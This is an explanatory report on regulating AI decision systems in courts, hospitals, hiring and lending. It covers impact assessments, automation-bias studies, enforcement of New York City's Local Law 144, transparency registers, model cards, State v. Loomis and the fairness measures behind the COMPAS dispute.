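The estimate of 280 people wrongly flagged assumes that 1,400 of the 2,000 defendants would return to court without trouble, and that the score wrongly flags 20% of them (its false positive rate). If judges jailed half of those 280 because of the score, 140 people a year would be jailed needlessly. An assessment that mentioned only "a risk of inaccurate results" would hide the scale of the problem from the people deciding whether to buy the product.

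The court must send the results of its assessment to the national authority that supervises AI products and update the assessment when circumstances change. Under the amended text of Article 27, it can refer to, or include parts of, the data protection assessment that European law may already require. The European Commission's AI Office must also produce a template questionnaire. These measures reduce duplication but could encourage copying, and a data protection assessment may cover access to criminal records in detail but contain little about who will be jailed because of them.

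Article 27 does not require the court to consult defendants, or to stop using the score if the assessment is unfavourable. The assessment is perhaps most useful later, as evidence. If the court predicted that 280 defendants would be wrongly flagged and took no action when 600 were, it would find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

### Whether people correct wrong advice

Most frameworks rely on a person to catch the system's errors. Article 26(2), quoted in Blue Note Logic's *Article 26*, requires a deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, so having someone sign the system's output is not enough.

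Time is often the scarcest resource. If a nurse receives 60 alerts in a 12-hour shift and needs 10 minutes to check each one, checking them all would take 10 hours, so she will have to dismiss many without looking into them, whatever her training. Authority can also be weaker in practice than on paper. A probation officer may be free to reject a risk score, but she will probably accept it more often if only rejecting it requires her supervisor's signature.

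A court can test the quality of oversight by including cases where the risk score is known to be wrong and counting how many of those errors judges catch. Counting how often judges reject scores doesn't measure this, because a judge who rejects 10% of scores may be rejecting the wrong 10%. Researchers have tested clinicians using cases with known errors, and the results are discouraging.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. They deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%.

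Explanations do not reliably solve the problem. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate without AI. Accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points when they saw predictions from an ordinary model and fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased one, such as a model that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients over 80. Some clinicians also saw images highlighting what the model had relied on, which should have exposed the bias. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement over the result without images. Without explanations, the average harm would cancel out the average benefit if about one prediction in five came from the biased model.

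Training may not be enough either. In a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, Qazi and colleagues studied 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. All of them diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT, but for half the physicians the researchers had planted errors in three of the six pieces of advice. Those physicians scored 73% and the others 85%, and the difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The model is now old, but this matters little because the researchers wrote the errors themselves.

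These experiments used written cases instead of real patients, and people may take less care when nobody can get hurt. Errors were also more common than they would be in a good product. This could make the results too pessimistic, because frequent errors do more harm, or too optimistic, because people who rarely see an error may stop looking for one. Similar experiments are harder to run on judges because there is often no correct answer to compare their decisions with. If a judge jails a defendant, nobody learns whether he would have come back to court, so researchers rely more on studies of actual release decisions.

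Human oversight is therefore a reasonable extra safeguard but a poor substitute for an accurate system. A hospital shouldn't accept biased alerts because it expects nurses to correct them. Asking judges or nurses to record a provisional decision before seeing the output, as in the Lisbon example, would at least show when the output changed their decision.

### Enforcement by complaint: New York City's Local Law 144

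The EU's high-risk duties do not apply yet, so evidence about enforcement has to come from older laws. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that screens or scores people for jobs and promotions. Since July 2023, employers using such software have had to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

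The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance to the next stage. Their selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied with it, though other laws may still forbid the tool.

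Few employers publish audit reports or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%). Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of these companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening, according to an industry report.

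A missing report could mean either that an employer is breaking the law or that it has no duty to publish, an ambiguity that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". As DLA Piper explains, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer that says its recruiters give more weight to the interview can therefore decide that the law does not apply, and outsiders cannot check.

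The audits that do exist are often incomplete. In 83% of those that Gerchick and colleagues examined, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. If the example above also included 50 applicants of unknown sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 40/150, or 0.27, and their impact ratio would be 0.53. If all 50 were women whom it selected, the ratio would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are extreme, but they found that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 under them, compared with 28% if the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones. Some auditors tested randomly generated scores, which can't show how the tool treats real people.

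The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and has relied mainly on complaints. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the city council that the agency she then led lacked expertise in AI and discrimination, had received no new resources to make up for this, and had not received many complaints.

The New York State Comptroller audited the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings that December. The agency had received only two complaints about hiring tools, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that one test caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Their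 firm, DCI, conducts bias audits under the law, so it has an interest in how the city enforces the law.

The agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way companies had published the results. One company can account for several violations, so fewer than 17 companies may have been responsible. The agency took its sample from lists of companies that had published audits, so neither review could count the employers that should have published an audit but did not, which may be the larger problem.

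The agency accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to handle complaints better and use technical experts more. But Timko and Schmidt report that it refused to study why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the auditors had found. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Limited resources are a fair excuse, but the agency cannot fairly cite a lack of evidence when it was waiting for complaints that often could not reach it.

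Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research division that can support data-heavy investigations. Algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. But even a well-funded agency will miss many violations if it waits for complaints from applicants who do not know that software rejected them.

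### Enforcement by examination: US fair lending law

Enforcement works differently in US lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate, and financial regulators can examine a bank for discrimination even if nobody has complained. The duty falls on the lender, which AI law would call the deployer, rather than on the company that sells it a credit score.

For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators. Everyone they interviewed at a regulated lender described a team specifically responsible for fair lending. Many lenders had also created their own version of risk tiers, with the deepest tests for models that decide who gets a loan or at what price and a lighter review for models further from the customer. The most thorough tests looked for disparate impact, which is unjustified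 harm to a protected group from a rule that appears neutral. Many lenders that found it searched for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model that does the same job with a smaller gap between groups.

The prospect of regulators' examinations was the main reason for this work and mattered more than private lawsuits. A lawyer at one lender said staff worried more about regulators because "we go through fair lending exams all the time". The lender documented its search for better models so that examiners could see it. Another interviewee had not seen regular bias testing in insurance and did not expect insurers to do it unless the law required it.

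Examinations also limited how much lenders did. Testing mostly covered race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that, although the law also protects other groups. Executives could overrule the fair lending team if they were willing to accept the legal risk. Some teams worked harder to justify a gap to the examiner than to close it. Regulators gave few precise instructions, which let some lenders try better methods and others do the minimum.

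The study describes practice and did not measure outcomes, so it can't show that borrowers experienced less discrimination. Its 35 interviewees are not a representative sample and include nobody from a small lender or a state regulator. They may also have described their own work too favourably. But they often criticised their employers, which makes their claim that examinations drove the work more credible.

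The contrast with New York supports the use of examinations, but other differences may also explain it. Lenders have had decades to adapt, regulators already inspected them for other reasons, and the agency assigned to enforce Local Law 144 had no experience in the field. Federal employment law would be a closer comparison because it is about as old as fair lending law and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces it almost entirely in response to complaints. Black and colleagues interviewed only people involved in finance, so they could not make that comparison directly.

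Examiners can also detect problems that individual victims cannot. A patient whom an alert misses does not know how quickly it warned nurses about others, but an examiner with the hospital's records can compare hundreds of patients. The authorities that enforce the EU AI Act will have similar powers, but any short of staff or technical knowledge may do no better than New York's agency.

Examinations are vulnerable because a government can stop them. Black and colleagues report that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, one of the US lending regulators, announced that it would no longer pursue bias cases based solely on statistical evidence. It later removed liability for disparate impact from its main regulation on lending discrimination. But courts have consistently found that the 1974 statute itself forbids disparate impact, and borrowers can still sue under it. Private lawsuits may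 be worth keeping even though they were a weaker influence on lenders, because they do not depend on who runs the regulator.

### Remedies for an injured person

A person harmed by a decision may want to have it reversed, learn how it was made or receive compensation. A defendant jailed because of a wrong risk score mainly needs the decision reversed, and the quickest route is usually a new bail hearing or an appeal. Neither requires a special AI law, but the defendant's lawyer has to know that the judge used a score.

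Compensation is harder to get. In the United States, judges are immune from claims for damages over their judicial decisions. Suing the maker of the score may also fail. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued over the death of her son, who she said was killed by a man released under New Jersey's pretrial risk assessment. A federal appeals court held that the assessment was not a "product" under the state's product liability law, because it was neither a tangible object nor distributed commercially. A company that sells its score could not rely on the lack of commercial distribution, but it might still avoid liability because the score is not a tangible object.

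An injured patient can sue the clinician or the hospital for malpractice if the care fell below the accepted professional standard and caused her injury. Software that issues alerts complicates both questions. A nurse could be negligent for ignoring a correct alert or for trusting an obviously wrong one, and the hospital may argue that the patient would have deteriorated anyway.

In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A patient injured because of a software alert will not have to prove that the company behind it was careless, only that the alert was defective and caused her injury. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company broke mandatory safety rules. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage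 to property and loss of data. It does not cover lost liberty, so it would do little for a defendant jailed for 30 days by mistake. He would have to rely on national law and on the European Convention on Human Rights, which gives a right to compensation for unlawful detention.

The AI Act itself gives neither the defendant nor the patient a right to compensation. Anyone can complain to the supervising authority under Article 85. Article 86 adds a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain harmful decisions, but only for systems listed in Annex III. The defendant could therefore request an explanation of his score, while the patient would have to rely on medical or data protection law for an explanation of her missed alert. The European Commission proposed separate rules to make it easier to sue over harm from AI but withdrew them in 2025.

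Both would also need evidence, but the minimum period for keeping logs is only six months, while a person may have years to bring a claim. A patient who first suspects a year after her injury that the software contributed to it may find that the hospital has lawfully deleted the logs.

US claimants can use civil rights law to challenge discrimination. The *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), from the Department of Justice and other federal agencies, confirmed that existing legal authorities apply to automated systems. A job applicant who suspects discrimination must first complain to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which can sue the employer or permit the applicant to sue.

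Some states have made such claims easier. Since January 2026, Illinois has made it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Applicants there do not have to prove intent. Connecticut has passed a law that bars employers from blaming the software as a defense, though courts may consider whether the employer tested for bias. These rules apply to discriminatory decisions, while Colorado's repealed duty of care would have required precautions in advance.

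Connecticut's treatment of bias testing addresses a problem that a lawyer described to Black and colleagues. A company that tests for bias when no law requires it can increase its legal risk, presumably because a bad result could become evidence against it. If a court can also count testing in the employer's favour, the employer has less reason to avoid testing.

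## Transparency towards the public, users and people affected

Complaints, lawsuits and examinations all depend on somebody knowing that an AI system exists. A defendant with a pretrial risk score needs to know more than that, perhaps including how often the score is wrong and why he was rated as dangerous. A court can disclose any of these facts without the others. For instance, it could announce on its website that judges see a score while the vendor keeps the error rates secret, or it could publish the error rates without giving a defendant the reason for his own result.

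Voters and journalists mainly need to know which systems an agency uses and for what. Nurses, and the committees that choose their hospitals' software, need to know how well the software works on patients like theirs. Defendants need reasons that they can check and dispute.

### Registers for the public

Several governments publish registers of the AI systems that public bodies use, but all of these registers leave out systems that matter in criminal justice or health care.

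| Register | Who must file | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| EU database, once the high-risk duties apply | Providers of Annex III systems, and public bodies that use them | Medical devices; the public cannot see entries for law enforcement and migration |
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Central government departments and some other national bodies | Police forces and local councils, unless they volunteer |
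| US federal AI inventories | Federal agencies, every year | Courts, state and local agencies, the military and intelligence agencies |
| New York City's Local Law 35 reports | City agencies, every year | Private organisations, and any tool that an agency fails to report |

Under the EU's AI Act, whether the public can read the register entry for a score could depend on who uses the score. If the Lisbon court registers a score under the Act's heading for the administration of justice, anyone will be able to read the entry, including a summary of the court's impact assessment. If the police register a similar score, the entry will go into a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can open, and it will not include such a summary.

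The usual argument for secrecy is that criminals could use the information to avoid detection. This is a good reason to hide which payments trigger a fraud alert, but a weak one for hiding a release score, because a defendant who learns how the score works cannot change his past convictions. The EU could have published the name and purpose of each police system and kept only the operational details secret.

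The British standard requires a short summary in plain language and a longer technical description of the data, the risks and the role of human staff. The government made the standard compulsory for central departments in 2024. Departments complied slowly, and the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the website had only 33 records in January of that year. Departments have published more since then.

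American federal agencies have disclosed far more, listing over 1,700 uses of AI in their combined inventory for 2024. But when the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, examined 20 agencies' inventories in 2023, it found incomplete or inaccurate entries in 15 of them.

New York City has been reporting its algorithmic tools for several years, and state auditors have twice examined how it governs AI. Their first audit, published in 2023, covered a sample of agencies, including the police and the child welfare service. According to Smart Cities Dive, the follow-up of 27 August 2026 found that the city had only partly implemented each of the first audit's three recommendations. It still had not finished its requirements for approving AI tools or its procedures for checking data quality and monitoring accuracy and bias.

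City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city also lacked a complete inventory and a formal process for handling public concerns. The city relied on agencies to report their own tools, and some risk assessments were voluntary. The city replied that its March 2026 report under Local Law 35 documented a record number of tools. This does not contradict the auditors' finding, since the number would rise if agencies reported more of their old tools or bought new ones.

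An auditor can check whether a register is complete only by comparing it with an independent list, such as the city's payments to software companies. The new Office of Algorithmic Accountability could make this comparison. The city was supposed to create it by June 2026 and had budgeted for six positions, but City & State found no further announcements about its work at the time of the audit.

### Documentation for users

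To judge whether a product will work on their ward, hospital staff need documentation of the model, often called a model card, because a register contains little information about this. The most detailed American rule on model cards comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal agency that certifies electronic record software. Hospitals need certified software to take part fully in some Medicare programmes, so the agency has considerable influence over what developers build.

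Since January 2025, developers of certified software that supply a predictive tool with it have had to give users 31 "source attributes". HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from a health technology association, lists some of them:

- who developed the tool and who paid for it;
- what it is meant for, and which uses are out of scope;
- what data the developer used to train and test it;
- whether it uses particular demographic data or data on patients' social circumstances.

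Users must be able to read the attributes in plain language, either on the screen or through a link. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared these attributes to a nutrition label.

The information about testing matters because the same alert software can perform much worse in a new hospital. Suppose an alert catches 80% of patients who deteriorate and wrongly flags 10% of those who do not. In the hospital where the company tested it, 100 of every 1,000 patients deteriorate. The alert correctly flags 80 of them and wrongly flags 90 other patients, so its predictive value, the share of its warnings that are right, is 47%. In a hospital where only 20 of every 1,000 patients deteriorate, it correctly flags 16 and wrongly flags 98, and its predictive value falls to 14%. A buyer who sees only the 47% will expect about one false alarm for every correct warning, but nurses in the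 second hospital will get about six.

Real products have similar problems. In *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 studies relevant to American hospitals and found inconsistencies between systems' performance before approval and in practice, as well as failures to test for bias in subgroups of patients. A model card written in good faith can therefore still mislead a hospital that does no testing of its own.

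In December 2025 ONC proposed withdrawing the requirement, and its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), did so in October. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post critical of the change, gives the requirement's end date as 28 December 2026. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that developers will also no longer have to manage the risks of their predictive tools as a condition of certification. ONC went ahead with withdrawing the requirement although it dropped many of its other planned cuts, removing 14 of its 60 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34.

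ONC gave its reasons in the Federal Register (2025). Developers had told it that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the attributes, and that the requirement was expensive and did not apply to technology companies outside the certification programme. The agency also knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had ever accessed the attributes, or that they had led a hospital to remove a bad algorithm.

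The lack of evidence is a fair criticism, but it does not show that the cards were useless. ONC made its proposal less than a year after the duty began and cited no study of how hospitals used the information. The developers who complained about the cost would also be better placed than the public to know how often anyone opened a card. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of commenters opposed the withdrawal, and some argued that the main readers were the committees that buy and monitor software. A committee might consult a card once, before a purchase that affects thousands of patients, so a low number of views would be weak evidence that the cards were useless.

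The official estimates are also inconclusive. Both are forecasts, and nobody has measured what the model cards achieved. ONC expects all of the final rule's cuts together to save $1.55 billion, the present value of about $108 million a year in perpetuity. When it introduced the attributes, it estimated that better choices of sepsis software alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it now believes that these benefits are not materialising.

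Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital group will probably get it. A small rural hospital has less bargaining power and fewer staff who could test the software, so it is likely to lose the most from the change.

The EU is moving in the opposite direction. Under Article 13 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must give deployers instructions that state the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for specific groups. But this duty will not apply to AI in medical devices until August 2028.

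### Notice and explanation for people affected

California has some of the most detailed American rules on what businesses must tell people about automated decisions. The rules fall under the state's consumer privacy law and take effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they apply only to businesses that meet at least one of three thresholds: annual revenue of about $28 million, personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing such information.

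The rules would not cover the county court's risk score, because a court is not a business. In most cases they would not cover a hospital's deterioration alert either, because the privacy law largely exempts patient records that medical privacy laws already protect. The rules could cover a for-profit hospital chain that uses software to reject applications for nursing jobs.

Whether they do depends on how much a person contributes to the decision. A system is covered if it "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that the business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Human involvement has three parts, and the reviewer must meet all of them:

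1. The reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output.
2. The reviewer analyses the output and any other relevant information.
3. The reviewer has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If the chain's recruiters meet this test, the rules on automated decisions do not apply and applicants get none of the rights below. A recruiter who reads only the score fails the second part. But the test sets no minimum time for each case, so an employer could describe a 90-second review as analysis. Reviewers who pass the test may still follow bad advice, as most of the radiologists did when Dratsch and colleagues gave them wrong suggestions.

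When the rules apply, the business must tell people about the system before or when it collects the information it plans to use. The notice must explain what kinds of personal information affect the output, how the business uses the output, what role people play and how to opt out. Afterwards, an applicant can ask how the system processed her information, what output it produced and how that output affected the decision. Colorado's law, which takes effect on the same day, requires most of the detail only after an adverse decision.

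California businesses must also offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. One exception covers software that only assesses how well an applicant could do a job, if it works and does not unlawfully discriminate. The rejected nurse might therefore learn the reasons but have no right to an appeal. The rules also don't entitle her to the software's error rate, so she could remain unaware that it often rejects good nurses.

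Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She must ask the deployer for the explanation, so the Lisbon defendant would ask the court, which may depend on the vendor for the answer. The right will matter little in practice until the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

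European data protection law already provides a similar right for some fully automated decisions outside criminal justice. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The judges held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data, and that handing over a complex formula would not be enough. They suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to show the information to a court or regulator, which would decide how much she could see.

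That kind of explanation is easy to give for a simple checklist. Suppose a pretrial score gives a defendant two points for being under 23, one for a pending charge and two for a missed hearing. His total is five, and four or more counts as high risk. If he learns the points, he can see that without the missed hearing he would have three and would not be high risk. He then knows it is worth finding the record proving he was in hospital that day.

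Complex models are harder to explain because a factor's effect can depend on all the others. Software can estimate how much each factor contributed, but different methods sometimes give different estimates for the same prediction. A general-purpose AI can also produce a fluent explanation that does not reflect how it reached its output. These problems are a strong reason to choose a simple model for decisions about liberty if it predicts about as well as a complex one.

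### Trade secrets and *State v. Loomis*

In the best-known American case about a secret score, a Wisconsin judge mentioned Eric Loomis's COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision. The scores, which were included in the report prepared for his sentencing, rated Loomis as a high risk. He had denied taking part in a 2013 drive-by shooting in La Crosse but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent.

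Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, treated the weights in its formula as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this secrecy prevented him from checking whether his sentence rested on accurate information. He also objected that the score took his sex into account and that it was based on how groups of people behave, which denied him an individualized sentence.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected these arguments in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers that went into the score, because they came from public records and from him, and that the sentencing judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it prohibited judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required any report containing the score to include a warning to judges that the formula was secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's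 population and that some studies had raised concerns about its treatment of minority offenders.

Checking the answers is less useful than the court assumed. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler describes how Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, was refused parole after a high COMPAS score despite an excellent record. He found a mistake in one of the answers, but he could not show how much it had affected his score because the weights were secret. In the checklist example, an error would have to be worth two points, not one, to change the defendant's category.

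The warnings have a similar weakness, because a judge who reads that a score may overestimate some defendants' risk does not know by how much, and so cannot tell whether to ignore the score or adjust it slightly. Wisconsin justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that her court's limited understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in deciding the case.

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017, and the decision still stands in Wisconsin. Other states have given defendants more information about the tools used against them. A 2019 Idaho law opens the data and records behind pretrial risk tools to public inspection, lets defendants see the calculations for their own scores, and stops vendors from using trade secrecy to block disclosure in criminal cases. It covers only pretrial tools, so it would not have helped a defendant like Loomis. In *State v. Pickett* (2021),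 a New Jersey appeals court let a defendant's experts examine the source code of DNA analysis software under an order protecting the company's secrets. This compromise sensibly lets the defence test the software without giving the code to competitors, but it helps only defendants who can find and pay for experts.

### Whether disclosure changes behaviour

There is little direct evidence that registers, model cards or notices change what organisations do, and research on older kinds of disclosure is a reason not to assume that they do. In 1998 Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades, and an influential study later credited the grades with a large fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning. In 2019 Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader re-examined the data and found no evidence that the grades had reduced illness. They attributed the apparent effect to a salmonella outbreak that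 had raised admissions before the grades began. Model cards are also much harder to understand than hygiene grades, and much harder to act on, because patients can seldom choose their hospital's alert system the way diners choose a restaurant.

More information can make users worse at spotting errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Participants who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its estimates. But they were no more likely to follow it when doing so would have helped, and they were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Participants had no training in valuing property and little at stake, so professionals might do better. But the clinicians in a study by Jabbour and colleagues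 also gained no significant protection from seeing what a biased model had relied on.

Disclosure seems to work better when it reaches someone with the skill and power to act. In Britain, campaigners learned that the Home Office was using nationality to sort visa applications by risk and took it to court. The department dropped the tool in August 2020, before the case was heard. In the Netherlands, a court stopped a system for detecting welfare fraud the same year, partly because the government had disclosed too little about how it worked. Later research also found improvements at companies whose products researchers had publicly named as biased. These are selected successes, and nobody tracks how many register entries go unread. Still, the cases suggest that governments should judge a register mainly by whether lawyers, journalists and auditors can use it to find and challenge a harmful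 system, and less by how many ordinary people visit it.

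## Fairness and how it is measured

An auditor who has a system's results still has to decide what would make them unfair. In 2016 a newsroom and a software company looked at the same risk scores for the same defendants and reached opposite conclusions about whether the scores were fair, mainly because they compared different rates.

### Three measures and why they conflict

Suppose a pretrial score flags some defendants as high risk. An auditor can ask whether two groups of defendants have:

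- equal selection rates, meaning that the score flags the same share of each group;
- equal error rates, meaning that the groups have the same false positive rate (the share wrongly flagged among people who do not have the predicted outcome) and the same false negative rate (the share missed among people who do);
- equal predictive value, meaning that the same share of flagged people in each group go on to have the outcome.

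Selection rates are the easiest to compare because the auditor doesn't need to know what happened to anyone afterwards. Error rates matter most to a defendant who would have returned to court, while a judge cares most about predictive value because she wants a high score to mean the same thing for every defendant. A related measure, calibration, compares the groups at each score to check, for example, that a 7 out of 10 carries the same risk in every group.

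Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a score with equal predictive value for two groups cannot also have equal error rates if the groups have different base rates (the outcome is more common in one group than in the other). Her proof depends on one formula, which follows from counting people. In a group of N people, p is the base rate, FPR is the false positive rate, FNR is the false negative rate and PPV is the predictive value.

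1. The number of people who have the outcome is pN. The score misses a share FNR of them, so it correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR).
2. A share PPV of all flags are correct and the rest are wrong, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one. If the predictive value is 60%, for example, there are two wrong flags for every three correct ones.
3. The number of wrong flags is therefore pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
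4. The number of people who do not have the outcome is (1 − p)N. Dividing the wrong flags by this number gives the false positive rate, and N cancels:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are identical, so any difference in p must produce a difference in FPR. The table shows this for two groups of 1,000 people each, both with a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40%.

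| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| People who have the outcome | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 180 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not have the outcome | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 30% |

The score's flags are correct equally often in both groups, and it misses the same share of true cases in each. Yet it wrongly flags harmless people in group A more than twice as often as harmless people in group B. Better programming cannot remove the conflict between these measures of fairness unless the score never flags anyone wrongly.

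Designers can choose which kind of equality to give up. If they hold group A's false positive rate at 17% and its predictive value at 60%, the score will miss 74% of the group's true cases instead of 40%. If they instead give both groups a 17% false positive rate and a 40% false negative rate, flags will be right 78% of the time in group A and 60% of the time in group B. Chouldechova thinks unequal predictive values may be the best choice in some cases, because allowing even a small difference makes it much easier to bring the error rates together.

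The right measure depends on what a flag leads to. If it leads to jail, the false positive rate deserves the most attention, because a false positive can mean that someone is jailed needlessly. A deterioration alert sends a nurse to the bedside, so a wrong flag wastes a few minutes, while a missed case could be fatal. The hospital should therefore look first at the false negative rate. Equal selection rates make sense for jobs or university places, but Chouldechova finds them hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. If two groups reoffend at different rates, a court could equalise selection rates only by flagging more low-risk people in one group or fewer high-risk people in the other.

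### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method behind the American newsroom's 2016 investigation. The reporters obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, kept those from the pretrial stage and matched them to later criminal records. They counted a score of 5 or more out of 10 as higher risk and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The table gives their results, with the first two rows calculated from their counts.

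| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| Selection rate (rated higher risk) | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be rated higher risk. Northpointe replied that a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp found the score well calibrated and argued that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had not shown that COMPAS itself was racially biased.

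Both sets of figures are consistent with Chouldechova's formula. For all defendants together, COMPAS had a predictive value of 61% and a false negative rate of 37%. If those rates had applied to both groups, with base rates of 51% and 39%, the false positive rates would still have been about 42% and 26%. Most of the gap ProPublica found therefore follows from the difference in base rates, and any score with equal predictive value would have had a similar problem.

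Northpointe and its defenders were right that unequal error rates do not prove a defect in the formula, but ProPublica was also right that the errors fell more heavily on Black defendants, which matters whatever the cause. Chouldechova showed how this gap can lead to unequal punishment. If a higher-risk rating adds a fixed penalty, the average penalty for defendants with no new arrest differs between groups by that amount multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the rating added 30 days in jail, Black defendants with no new arrest would spend, on average, over six days longer there than their white counterparts. Differences in criminal records do not fully explain the gap. Among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, past offences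 and the seriousness of the charge.

In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found that ProPublica had applied the two-year cutoff incorrectly, which raised the overall reoffending rate in its data from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake changes the predictive values but has little effect on the error rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

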